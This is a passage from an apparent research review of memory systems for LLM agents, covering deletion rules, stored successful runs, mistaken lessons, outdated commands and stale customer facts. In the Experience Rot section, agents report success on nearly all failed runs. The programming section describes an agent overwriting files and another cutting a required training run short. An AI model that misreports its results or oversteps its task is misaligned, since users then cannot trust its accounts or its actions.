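Deletion helped all three agents when the scores were reliable, but with the language model's scores it lowered the network agent's performance by 7.6 points, to well below its level with a fixed store. Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop to the evaluator's limited knowledge of the task, which led it to misjudge answers and discard useful records. A poor evaluator does more harm when deletion is used because its errors affect which records are added and, each time it grades a later task, which are removed.

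Even a correct score doesn't identify which retrieved case contributed to a failure. The health-record agent retrieves four cases at a time, and all four get the same score for the answer. A sound case that happens to match hard questions will therefore collect failures and may be deleted. Xiong and colleagues found that deleted records had much lower output similarity than surviving ones, at about the same input similarity. That fits their account of misaligned replay, but it would also fit an agent that had sensibly ignored some cases and then failed because the questions were hard.

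A cruder rule removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved during a set period. With ground-truth filtering, it shrank the health-record store from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy. Combining it with the history-based rule gave 42.9% with only 248 records. (The paper's formula for the combination deletes a record only when both rules agree, which ought to leave a larger store than either rule alone. The reported stores are mostly smaller, so the agents probably deleted a record when either rule applied.)

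### Learning from successes in ALFWorld

ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks. To put a clean apple in the fridge, for example, the agent has to find the apple, wash it in the sink and take it to the fridge. It types each step as a short command and reads a description of what happened. The simulator reports whether the agent completed the task, so a system can store only its successful runs without anyone having to judge them.

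Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, used this method to build a store from 3,500 practice tasks. Their agent used GPT-4o mini, started with 18 human-written examples and retrieved six examples at every decision. They ran the same procedure on InterCode-SQL, where the agent queries databases, and Wordcraft, where it combines elements to make new ones. The figures are success rates on test tasks, averaged over five runs.

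| Store | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| With all successful runs | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Best whole stores kept | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| Most useful runs kept | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| Both methods | 93% | 82% | 69% |

Most of the ALFWorld gain came from simply saving successful runs. This helped about as much as using a better model, since GPT-4o with only the human examples scored 88%. The baseline prompt already included human examples, so the 16 points are what the agent's own runs added. Most of the improvement came in the first quarter of the practice tasks.

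Sarukkai and colleagues found that five agents practising on the same tasks could end up with stores of past runs of quite different quality. Each agent has slightly different early successes by chance, and the differences grow because those successes steer later runs. To limit this, they built five stores side by side and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best, judged by success on recent practice tasks. Jia and Li also found that the sample of practice runs mattered in simulated driving, where it determined whether memory helped at all.

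The other method scores each run by its usefulness as an example:

$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i} o_i\, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_{i} f_i(\tau)}$$

The sum covers the tasks in which the agent retrieved run τ. The outcome *oᵢ* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and *fᵢ*(τ) counts how many times the agent retrieved the run during task *i*. If the agent retrieved a run six times during a task it completed and twice during each of two tasks it failed, the run scores 6/10, even though the agent failed two of the three tasks. For each practice task, the system then keeps only the highest-scoring successful run across the five stores.

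This is close to Xiong and colleagues' deletion rule. Both rest on the observation that an agent may complete a task despite a bad decision, which then does harm when a later run repeats it. Sarukkai and colleagues built a second set of stores from the lowest-scoring successful runs. On ALFWorld and Wordcraft, these did worse at every size than the stores of high-scoring successful runs.

Selection needs a lot of data. After 100 practice tasks, the agent that used both methods scored 81% on ALFWorld, below the 84% it scored when it kept every success. Building five stores also takes five times as much practice. The final 93% is only four points above the result from keeping every success, and the spread between runs is about three points. The evidence for saving verified successes is therefore stronger than the evidence for sorting them.

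### Mistaken lessons that come back

Many agents also store lessons condensed from their runs. A bad lesson is harder to get rid of than a bad record. For example, an agent that fails to find a mug in one cabinet might write down that mugs are never in cabinets, then search only tables and worktops for the next twenty tasks. If someone then deletes the lesson, the twenty runs remain, and none of them shows a mug in a cabinet. When the agent next summarises its experience, it may well write the same lesson again.

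Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use the term error reproduction for cases where a faulty lesson shapes what an agent does and the resulting runs produce a new lesson with the same fault. This differs from error propagation, in which a faulty record or lesson does harm because the agent retrieves it again.

The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps past runs and their outcomes but never the lessons drawn from them. Before each task, the agent retrieves about five past runs and either reads them as they are or condenses them into temporary guidance: action patterns from successes, a higher-level plan, or warnings drawn from failures. A selector chooses among these options based on how well each worked on similar recent tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call. The system discards the guidance after the task and writes new guidance to suit the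 next one.

Wang and colleagues compared this with three permanent stores on ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (simulated school science experiments). Each agent went through ten rounds of practice and then attempted new tasks with its store frozen. The table shows the average across the three sets of tasks for each of three open models.

| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | All |
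|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Runs | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Lessons | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Runs and lessons | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Runs with temporary guidance | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

On average, every kind of memory beat having none, despite the paper's title. Adding stored lessons to stored runs made some agents worse. It removed nearly all of Llama's gain from memory and reduced Qwen's, but slightly increased Gemma's. Temporary guidance was best overall and needed the fewest model calls on average, because the agents sometimes used the runs directly and sometimes finished tasks in fewer steps.

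The selector could account for part of that lead, since the permanent stores had no comparable component. In a closer comparison, both versions keep the guidance for the current task and differ only in what happens to it afterwards.

| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
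| Qwen, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the guidance halved Llama's success rate on ALFWorld, leaving it slightly below its 29.3% with no memory. Differences of 28 and 12 points over three runs are hard to dismiss as chance.

The smaller differences for Qwen are less reliable. The selector gives older results slightly less weight, and its performance is sensitive to the size of that reduction. Qwen scored 96.0% on ALFWorld at the chosen decay factor of 0.998, but 87.3% at 0.990 and 88.7% with no decay. Both of those lower scores are below that of the version that stored its guidance. Nothing about the method explains why such a small change has such a large effect. Either the results vary more between runs than three runs can show, or the chosen value happened to suit these tasks.

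The experiment also shows that storing lessons can hurt performance, but it doesn't quite show that error reproduction is the reason. Stale or badly matched lessons would also hurt performance each time the agent retrieved them, even without a cycle of repeated errors. Wang and colleagues did find associations between earlier lessons and later ones drawn from runs that the earlier lessons had influenced. But they flagged lessons as faulty because they were associated with lower success, which doesn't establish that those lessons caused the failures. They also point out that discarding guidance doesn't end the cycle, because its influence remains in the stored runs.

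Condensed lessons did better in tic-tac-toe and in the physics puzzles. The tic-tac-toe agent rewrites its rules after every round, so a mistaken rule has less time to affect the record. The same few principles also hold in every game of tic-tac-toe, whereas a lesson about where to find mugs can be true in one kitchen and false in another.

### Fifty records or a hundred

A store that grows with every task will eventually need a limit. That limit could discard useful records, but it made very little difference on ALFWorld. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) ran GPT-5 mini with a store of every past run and with stores of at most 50. Some of the small stores kept only the newest records. Others scored each record by a weighted sum of features, including its success, its age, how often the agent had used it and how much it repeated other records, and dropped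 the lowest-scoring ones. Reddy chose the weights by hand in one version and tuned them by automatic search in another.

In another test, he polluted the store by following every real record with three failed attempts at the same task, so three quarters of the records written to it were junk. In a third test, the agent built its store on 100 tasks and then used it on 50 others without changing it. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

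| Store | Ordinary (of 100, mean of two runs) | Polluted (of 100) | New tasks (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 88 | 39 |
| Every record | 97.5 | 95 | 47 |
| Newest 50 | 96.0 | 94 | 48 |
| Best 50, weights set by hand | 97.5 | 96 | 48 |
| Best 50, tuned weights | 96.0 | 97 | 49 |

Having a memory clearly helped the agent, but it hardly mattered which 50 records the memory held. Even with a store that dropped records at random, the agent solved 96 of 100 ordinary tasks in each of two runs. Over 200 tasks, where a limit of 50 means discarding three quarters of the records, it solved 190 to 192 with the small stores and 192 with the full store. Reddy says the agent succeeded so often that a better store could have improved the results only slightly.

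In the polluted test, the stores differed more clearly in what they retrieved. Reddy counted a retrieved record as relevant if it was a success at the same kind of task with the same object or the same destination. With every record kept, the relevant share fell from 20.2% to 12.4% when he added the junk. The full store also had the highest average similarity between the current task and its retrieved records, because a failed attempt at an identical task has a high cosine similarity to it. With the newest 50 records kept, the relevant share fell from 15.8% to 3.8%, because each task now added four records and the store covered only the last dozen tasks. With the tuned weights, the share barely changed, from 16.9% to 16.6%. This would be expected, since the score rewards success and penalises repetition, and the junk consists of repeated failures. Reddy acknowledges that the test suits his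 method.

Retrieving a higher share of relevant records did not reliably mean solving more tasks. On the 50 new tasks, the full store retrieved relevant records 45.2% of the time, far more than any of the small stores in the table, but the agent solved the fewest tasks with it. The difference was only one or two tasks, though in the robot experiments a higher ranking score also did not reliably mean more solved tasks.

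A store full of failures did this agent little harm, but storing everything badly hurt the health-record and driving agents. GPT-5 mini is a stronger model, and ALFWorld is an easier test for it. The records also differ. Reddy's include the outcome, so the agent could see that an attempt had failed, whereas Xiong and colleagues stored a task and an output with nothing to mark a wrong one. If the missing outcomes explain the difference, much of the harm from an agent's own mistakes comes from not knowing that they were mistakes. Rerunning Reddy's polluted test without the outcomes would test this explanation.

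## Simulated household and science tasks where a past success no longer fits

Saving only successful runs keeps an agent's mistakes out of its store, but a successful run can become a bad example if the commands, tools or facts in it later change. It can also be a bad example if its task looks like the current one but has the opposite goal. The record doesn't show either problem, whereas the failed runs in Reddy's polluted store could at least be recognized as failures.

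### Old commands in ALFWorld

In *Memp*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave ALFWorld agents full records of past successes, and the agents solved many more tasks. Li and colleagues reused 252 successful runs from that project on a version of ALFWorld with newer commands, where the runs hurt performance. They tested two open Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and a small OpenAI model, each on 134 tasks.

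| Model | No retrieved runs | Full past runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.4% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 69.4% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 78.4% | 59.7% |

With past runs in the prompt, gpt-5.4-mini failed 38 tasks that it had solved without them and solved 13 that it had failed without them. If the runs made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about six times in 10,000.

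Li and colleagues do not list the commands that changed, but one was probably the command for putting an object down. According to *StateAct* (2024), the December 2024 release of ALFWorld replaced commands like "put apple 1 in/on table 1" with "move apple 1 to table 1". An agent that copied the old command could find an apple, wash it and carry it to the fridge, then fail to put it inside.

### Long prompts or wrong commands?

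For the Qwen models, the program retrieved ten runs per task, which took up about 15,400 tokens. The harm could have come from the prompt's length, irrelevant material in it or the old commands. Summarising the runs would have changed all three at once, so Li and colleagues kept the same retrieved runs and changed their length and commands separately.

| Retrieved material in the prompt | Mean tokens | 14B | 72B |
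|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full runs, old commands | 15,401 | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Shortened runs, old commands | 2,004 | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full runs, new commands | 15,342 | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Shortened runs, new commands | about 1,500 | 70.9% | 83.6% |

Removing 87% of the text recovered only three points for the 14B model, while rewriting 19 of 877 lines into the current format, with almost no change in length, recovered 62 points. The old commands therefore caused nearly all of the harm. If those line counts are typical of a prompt, the program changed about two lines in each of the ten runs, which would be consistent with a change to the command for putting things down.

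The evidence is less clear for the 72B model. Shortening the runs recovered 11.2 of the 17.9 points it had lost. The long prompt may have distracted the model, but a shorter prompt also contains fewer old commands to copy. Even when full runs contained the right commands, the model scored only 0.8 points higher than it did without retrieval.

### Rewriting a run before the model reads it

Li and colleagues then built MATE, a program that converts retrieved runs into a shorter, up-to-date form. It makes no extra calls to a language model and works in five steps:

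1. It deletes the old instructions at the start of each run, so that they cannot conflict with the current ones.
2. It splits the run into single actions and pairs each with the simulator's messages just before and just after it. A record might show that the agent was holding an apple at an open fridge, the command it gave, and that the apple was then in the fridge.
3. It rewrites any command that exactly matches an entry in a fixed list of old and new forms. It leaves all other commands alone.
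4. It arranges the result to suit the type of task. For household tasks, it lists the records in order. For travel planning, it drops the old trip's details and keeps the kinds of requirement that a plan must meet, such as meals and total cost, next to the current traveller's own requirements.
5. It adds a note about the current interface, then fits in as many complete records as it can within a limit of about 2,000 tokens.

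MATE can't infer the meaning of unfamiliar commands, so a developer has to supply the list for step 3. The developer also chooses the step 4 arrangement in advance for a whole benchmark.

With MATE, the 14B model solved 81.3% of tasks and the 72B model 93.3%, using about a tenth of the tokens that full runs take. MATE improved on no retrieval by 9.0 percentage points for the 14B model and 6.0 for the 72B model. After correction for multiple tests, only the 72B model's gain was statistically significant (p = 0.021, against 0.065 for the 14B model).

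Most of the extra structure had no measurable benefit. Li and colleagues also gave the models a bare list of the corrected commands, without the messages before and after each one. With this list, which took only 290 tokens, the models solved 79.1% and 91.8% of tasks. The 14B model solved 15 tasks with MATE that it failed with the bare list, and failed 12 with MATE that it solved with the bare list. For the 72B model, the counts were five and three.

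Without step 3, the 14B model's success fell to 51.5%. This was still much higher than the 23.1% it achieved with shortened runs in their original form, even though the commands were equally out of date in both. Some other part of MATE must therefore have reduced the harm from the outdated commands. The note about the current interface is the obvious candidate, but Li and colleagues did not test MATE without it. Leaving the old instructions in place lowered success to 73.1%, a drop that was not significant.

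### Where full runs worked as well or better

When the stored runs matched the current task, there was much less to repair. Li and colleagues repeated the ALFWorld test with fresh runs and also used two other benchmarks, ScienceWorld and TravelPlanner. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a text simulation of primary-school science. An agent moves between ten connected places and carries out 30 kinds of task, such as melting a substance or building a circuit to test whether a fork conducts electricity. In TravelPlanner, a trip plan passes only if it meets every requirement.

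| Test | No retrieved runs | MATE | Full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld with fresh runs, 14B | 72.4% | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| ScienceWorld, 14B | 25.5% | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| TravelPlanner, 14B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| TravelPlanner, 72B | 0.3% | 6.4% | 11.3% |

The same 14B model solved 20.1% of the same 134 household tasks with a store of old runs and 79.9% with a store of fresh ones. A developer who tested only one of these stores would reach the wrong conclusion about retrieval in general.

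In ScienceWorld, full runs and MATE performed about equally well. In travel planning, full runs were clearly better for the 72B model, probably because the parts of a trip depend on each other. An expensive hotel on the first night leaves less money for meals on the third, and a full run shows how an earlier plan handled this, while MATE's version keeps only the categories. Even with full runs, nearly nine in ten plans failed.

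### Changes that produce no error

In ALFWorld, a command in the wrong format fails visibly, but online services sometimes accept an outdated request and ignore the part they do not recognise. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on this problem in three small simulated services: a calendar, a task list and a mail client.

Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. In the calendar, for example, the field for participants was "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. The agent first completed a task successfully, then got a similar task on either the same version or the other one. If the version changed and the agent used the earlier field name, the calendar accepted the request but stored an event with no participants.

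In the hardest condition, the meaning of a number changed and the documentation did not explain it. For instance, a priority of 1 might be the highest or the lowest. Agents without earlier experience succeeded 63% of the time, mostly by guessing the usual convention. Those with valid experience always succeeded, while those with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time.

Clearer documentation helped agents without experience much more than those with outdated experience. When the tool's definition listed the new field, agents with outdated experience still failed about half of the tasks. One model noticed that a field was no longer in the definition but used it anyway, reasoning: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." With complete documentation, the agents reported success in 347 of the 348 runs that failed.

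Agents seem to fail mainly because experience stops them from checking. At most 6% of agents with experience searched the documentation before acting, whether or not their experience was valid. Among agents with outdated experience, the success rate fell from 46% with one earlier task in the conversation to 26% with ten.

In most of these tests, the earlier task was in the same conversation rather than retrieved from a store. Xu and colleagues also tried memory files, reusable scripts and retrieved notes. With these, agents scored 20 to 30 points lower when the experience was outdated than when it was valid. The gap was 53 points when the experience was in the conversation. Agents with notes checked the documentation more often, but nobody has tested whether this explains the smaller gap.

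Telling the agent that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling it to read the documentation raised success to 99% if the instruction came with the request and the documentation had the answer. If the documentation was incomplete, the same instruction left success at 25%. The most dependable remedy was to make the agent check what the service had stored and correct any mistake. This gave 91% success with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but took more than twice as many model calls. MATE's rewriting needs far less computation, but a developer can only use it after learning of the change.

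### Finding a living thing with the wrong procedure

A mismatched case can be harmful even if nothing has changed since the agent stored it. In the earlier *STRATA* example, in which an agent followed a procedure for the opposite goal, the task was to find a living thing in ScienceWorld. The agent was Hermes, an open-source program with a built-in memory. It scored −100 with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −80 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while an agent without memory solved the task.

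*STRATA* does not reproduce the procedure, but one ScienceWorld task would fit. *Knowledge-enhanced Agents for Interactive Text Games* (2023) shows an agent that must find a non-living thing, focus on it and move it to a purple box in the workshop. The agent focuses on an electrical switch and goes on to get full marks. The instructions for finding a living thing could be the same apart from one word, so an encoder would probably give the two tasks very similar vectors. An agent that copied the earlier steps to find a living thing would wrongly choose the switch again.

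Hermes also did badly overall, averaging 48.3 on ScienceWorld with the Flash model, compared with 75.7 for an agent without memory. The test had only 23 tasks, but the 27-point gap must involve several of them, because one task falling from 100 to −100 lowers the average by 8.7 points. Hermes's memory may not be responsible for the whole gap, since Hermes is a complete agent framework and the no-memory agent is a simpler program.

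### Links between opposite procedures

STRATA, the memory system that the paper proposes, tries to prevent such mix-ups in two ways. It labels each stored procedure with tags for the application, the operation (such as heating) and the object (such as tin), and includes them in the similarity score:

$$s = 0.40\,c + 0.25\,g + 0.30\,J + 0.05\,w$$

Here *c* is the cosine similarity between the current task and what the procedure does, *g* is the cosine similarity between the task and the procedure's stated purpose, and *w* measures shared words. *J* is the number of tags the task and the procedure share, divided by the number of distinct tags across both.

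The tags help most when the store holds an exact match. Suppose the task is to heat tin, and consider only the operation and object tags. A procedure for heating tin has *J* = 1, which adds 0.30 to its score. Procedures for cooling tin and for heating lead each share one of three different tags with the task, so each gets only 0.10. If the store has no procedure for heating tin, the tags don't rank heating lead above cooling tin, and the text similarity may well favour the wrong one.

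STRATA's second safeguard deals with this by linking any two procedures whose operations are opposites, even if they involve different objects. When the search finds one, the program also fetches the other and adds a prominent warning not to confuse them. The table shows the effect of these links with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Version | ScienceWorld score | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 78.7 | 89.5% | 43.8% |
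| Links placed by hand | 89.8 | 95.4% | 44.9% |
| Links placed by rule | 96.7 | 98.6% | 45.6% |

WebArena tests agents on websites, where opposite operations are rarer, which may explain why the links helped less there. The ScienceWorld gain of 18 points is weaker evidence than the ALFWorld gain, which amounts to about 12 of 134 tasks. With only 23 ScienceWorld tasks, two going from −100 to 100 would produce roughly the same gain. Scores in the main ScienceWorld comparison also varied between runs, with standard deviations from 3.6 to 15 points depending on the system.

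The rule recognises only two pairs of opposites: heat and cool, and create and delete. "Living" and "non-living" describe objects, not operations, so it is unclear whether the rule would catch the failure that motivated it. In three tasks designed as traps, the search supplied the right warning and procedure every time, but the model still had to act on them.

Removing the tags lowered the average across all benchmarks by 13.1 points, while removing the links lowered it by 6.5. So a better retrieval key prevented more failures than the warnings did.

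### When a mismatched procedure did no harm

A poor match does not always mislead a model. Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, gave the small model qwen3:8b a shopping procedure that no longer suited the task. The procedure was to find the cheapest suitable product in each category and add up the prices. In one test, this gave a total of $8, but a pair of more expensive products cost only $7 after a discount. The model found the $7 pair with every version of the procedure and with no procedure at all.

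In 32 answers covering four kinds of mismatch, the model never made the error that following the stored procedure would have caused. Eight of those answers came from prompts without a procedure, and each prompt ran only once, so the test could easily have missed rarer errors. In an earlier pilot, the model found a $20.00 basket without a procedure but chose a $36.80 basket with each of two versions of the procedure. Follow-up tests did not show a repeated pattern.

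The shopping prompts contained a short table with everything the model needed to find the right answer. An agent in ScienceWorld has to search several rooms, so it has more reason to rely on a stored plan. But clear evidence in the prompt isn't always enough, since the agents in the calendar test often used the old field even though the prompt listed the new one.

### Exact steps or general advice

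*STRATA* describes a trade-off between concrete procedures, which an agent can carry out directly, and abstract advice, which is safer but less useful. Its results show the danger of concrete procedures but not their advantage. Hermes, which stores concrete procedures, scored lower on every benchmark than ReasoningBank, which stores general lessons about reasoning.

Two sets of tests on ALFWorld provide better evidence. Both used Qwen2.5-72B and compared full runs with scripts, which are general procedures that a model writes from those runs.

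| Tests | No stored runs | Full runs | Scripts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues (*Memp*) | 41.3% | 69.6% | 61.9% | 77.2% |
| Li and colleagues, old commands | 87.3% | 69.4% | 90.3% | 62.7% |

In the *Memp* tests, full past runs worked better than scripts, and using both worked best. When the stored commands were outdated, scripts worked best and using both worked worst. A script can say "put the clean apple in the fridge" without giving the exact command, so a new command format should affect it less.

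The two rows come from different set-ups, so only the order within each row is a fair comparison. Li and colleagues keep a human-written example in every prompt, which may partly explain why their model did so well without retrieval. That left much less room for stored runs to improve the results.

This helps explain why studies disagree about condensed experience. Exact steps are useful while they still work, and a developer who expects the commands to change has reason to store general advice too. But adding advice to outdated runs did not protect the agent, so the developer still needs to correct or remove the old steps.

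### Outdated facts in customer records

Facts such as addresses and agreed refunds change far more often than commands and procedures do. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents that had to act on facts from earlier sessions in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a customer might agree to a partial refund in one session, and the agent has to pay it in a later session without being told the amount again. Agents without memory almost never succeeded at such tasks.

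They compared five memory designs:

- full transcripts of all earlier sessions
- retrieval of the most similar records
- a summary that a model rewrites after each session
- a fact store in which new values replace old ones
- a hybrid of the fact store and retrieval

Outdated records were inserted into the customer-support memories of a gpt-4.1-mini agent, at rates of 10% and 30%, to measure the harm they cause. At 30%, success fell by 25 points with the hybrid and by 20 with the fact store, apparently because the model that extracted facts for the store accepted outdated records too. An earlier version of the fact store, which extracted facts with fixed text patterns, had lost at most 5 points.

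Testing several designs, rates and kinds of bad record makes it more likely that some result will look significant by chance. Mishra and Mishra therefore used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. With *m* tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/*m*, the next below 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on. Only the hybrid's loss remained significant after correction (adjusted p = 0.030). The fact store's loss had a p-value of 0.013 before correction but was not significant afterward. Contradictory and irrelevant records had small, nonsignificant effects. On the simplest tasks, the benefit of having any of the five memories remained significant after correction in all three areas of work.

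The fact store's estimated loss was nearly as large as the hybrid's, so its result does not show that it is safe. The hybrid has an extra weakness because its retrieval half can return old values that the fact store has already replaced.

### Correct values that agents did not use

The opposite failure was also common. In the hardest tasks, the user changed a fact in a later session, and the agent had to act on the latest value. The retrieval design put that value in the prompt in 55 tests, but gpt-4.1-mini acted on it in only 30 of them.

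In the other 25, the agent may still have been using its memory. Retrieval often returned the old and new values together, with no dates to show which was current, and the agent sometimes picked the old one, averaged the two or asked the user. The count may also slightly understate how often the agent used the right value. A program checked whether that value appeared in the agent's action, and a person who reviewed 100 cases disagreed with the program in seven. In all seven, the agent had used the value but the program had missed it, usually because the format was different.

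A larger experiment with three models tested updated facts again. Across the models and areas of work, success ranged from 30% to 95% with retrieval, from 70% to 100% with the fact store and from 80% to 100% with summaries. With full transcripts, every model succeeded every time. Summaries beat retrieval by 28 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, and each difference remained significant after correction for 250 tests (p ≤ 0.0002).

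Retrieval was also the least consistent design. In customer support, gpt-4.1-mini with retrieval succeeded in 45%, 90% and 75% of tasks across three random seeds. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, did better, but it too was weaker with retrieval, succeeding in 75% of tasks compared with 100% for both summaries and the fact store.

Some failures to use a correct value may be good judgment. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 75% of the updated-refund tasks, even with full transcripts. It quoted the right amounts but declined to pay and asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. The test counted these as failures, but a shop worried about fraud might prefer an agent that asks for approval in such cases.

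## Choosing past runs better and training models to use them

Similarity search doesn't measure whether a past run will help. *Memory Transfer Learning* tested having a language model choose or adapt the runs for programming agents, and both methods did worse than plain similarity search. Other systems measure how much a case helps, show it only when the agent is in trouble, or train the model to use retrieved cases. Training produced the largest gains, but only when the store contained runs of the right kind of task.

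### Lessons from other kinds of programming

The agents ran mainly on GPT-5 mini and worked on six sets of tasks, from short competition problems to bugs in large codebases and machine-learning research. For each task, a program retrieved three records from the other sets, so an agent fixing a bug might see a record of a competition problem. The records took one of four forms: full runs (commands and their results), workflows (reusable sequences of commands), summaries (what happened and why), or insights (general lessons that name no specific files).

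| Records in the prompt | Solved in at least one of three attempts | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 43.5% |
| Full runs | 53.4% | 43.8% |
| Workflows | 53.8% | 44.9% |
| Summaries | 54.6% | 45.1% |
| Insights | 56.0% | 45.4% |

Insights worked best, but they raised the share of tasks solved within three attempts by only 3.7 points and the success rate per attempt by only 1.9 points. Full runs barely improved the success rate per attempt, and on command-line tasks they lowered the share solved within three attempts from 31.5% to 27.0%.

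GPT-5 then categorized what had helped in each task that the agent solved with insights but had failed without them. Only 5.5% of the benefit came from algorithms. Much of the rest came from working habits, such as making small edits, writing a quick test and checking the required output format. In one case, an insight from a competition problem recommended running short test scripts straight from the command line. The agent used this advice while fixing a bug in the web framework Django that it had failed to fix without records.

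Habits like these suit almost any programming task, so a fixed list of them in every prompt might have worked as well as retrieval. The paper does not report that comparison. In simulated driving, one sentence of general advice prevented more collisions than any set of retrieved cases.

When records caused failures, the agents had often applied something from the old task that did not fit the new one. One agent, asked to complete a C++ program, copied a workflow for writing a file in R and overwrote the existing files without checking their structure. General lessons could also mislead agents, such as the lesson to check that data files and models were in place before a long experiment. One agent used this to justify a short trial run of a maze-solving program instead of the full training it should have done.

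On three of the six sets, agents solved more tasks with the three nearest records unchanged than with records a language model had picked or rewritten. In one version, the search found 20 candidates and the model picked the three it rated most helpful. In another, the model rewrote the retrieved records to suit the new task. With three chances at each task, the agents solved 58.4% without records, 59.8% with the model's picks, 60.8% with rewritten records and 63.0% with the three nearest records unchanged.

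The paper suggests that it is hard to predict at the start of a long task what knowledge the agent will need later. For example, a model choosing records for a bug report might pick several about similar errors, when the agent will fail because it never tests its fix. The paper did not test this explanation, and the gap between 59.8% and 63.0% is only about nine tasks out of roughly 290. MATE's rewriting of outdated commands did help, but it applied a known correction rather than guessing what would be useful.

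### Measuring what a case adds

A more direct approach is to run the model with and without a case and compare the results. *MemCredit* (2026) did this at single moments in 45 ALFWorld tasks, recreating the same situation each time and varying which memories the agent could see. Over 1,041 such tests, a memory's similarity to the situation had essentially no overall association with its usefulness. If a search had already selected these memories for similarity, the result doesn't show that random memories would work as well. On average, a memory helped about six times as much when the agent was failing (0.176) as when it was not (0.029).

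A single pair of runs is weak evidence, because a model may succeed once and fail once by chance. *SpatialCraft* (2026) therefore repeats each task and makes each lesson available in a random half of the attempts. The difference in average outcome between attempts with and without the lesson estimates its effect, and a negative difference indicates that the lesson does harm. The earlier rule for deleting records by past usefulness does not include this comparison. *UpliftMem* (2026) measures the benefit of a whole set of memories, so it can account for cases that help only in combination.

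*ExpGraph* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026; system later renamed ExpHarness) used the same kind of comparison to train a retrieval controller. The system stores short lessons from past successes and failures and links those with similar meanings. For each new task, the controller, a small language model, sets two numbers that determine how far the search spreads along the links from the closest matches and how much past usefulness counts relative to similarity. The system then gives the ten highest-scoring lessons to the model that does the task, whose weights stay fixed. The controller has no option to skip retrieval.

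During training, the fixed model does each task once with the lessons and once without them. The gain from retrieval is the difference between its two scores:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}}$$

Feng and colleagues use Δ plus *s* with lessons as the reward, so the score with lessons counts twice. They added the second term to discourage retrieval that improves on a weak baseline but still gives poor results.

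An invented example shows how much the extra term matters. Suppose the program retrieves lesson A only for easy tasks, which the model always solves even without the lesson. It retrieves lesson B for hard tasks, which the model always fails without the lesson, and with B the model solves half of them. With lesson C, the model fails half of the tasks that it would always solve without the lesson.

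| Lesson | Score without | Score with | Difference | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

A looks best by success rate alone, and B looks no better than C. The simple difference ranks B first and shows that C is harmful. A ties with B under the full reward, although A contributes nothing. The system also gives the same reward to all ten lessons in a prompt, so a useless lesson can gain credit from a useful one.

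For a single task, subtracting the score without lessons doesn't change which search settings are best, because that score is the same whatever the program retrieves. The subtraction matters when the system compares lessons retrieved for different tasks.

Feng and colleagues tested the trained system on ALFWorld and on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps for email, shopping and similar jobs. The table gives average success across both, weighted by the number of tasks.

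| Model doing the tasks | No memory | Best competing method | ExpHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (smaller) | 25.1% | 44.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (larger) | 38.3% | 55.3% | 62.3% |

Compared with the best competing method, the smaller model gained 9.4 points (21.4%) and the larger one 7.0 points (12.7%). On exam questions, mathematics problems and short programming tasks, the relative gains were 12.1% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 4.5% for one with 8 billion. The smaller model benefited more in both comparisons, but Qwen and Gemini differ in much more than size, so size may not be the reason.

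The improvement over no memory is large, but it is unclear how much comes from the with-and-without comparison, because the team did not test a reward without that comparison. When the team changed one part of the design at a time, replacing the linked store with a plain similarity search caused the largest drop. That change affected both which lessons were candidates and how the program ranked them. One competing memory system, Mem0, scored below the no-memory baseline with both models.

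### Waiting until the agent is in trouble

If memories help most when an agent is failing, a program could withhold them until then. XMind retrieves a driving case only after the estimated risk rises. In *AdaMEM* (2026), the agent proposes an action, then answers yes or no to seeing past experience.

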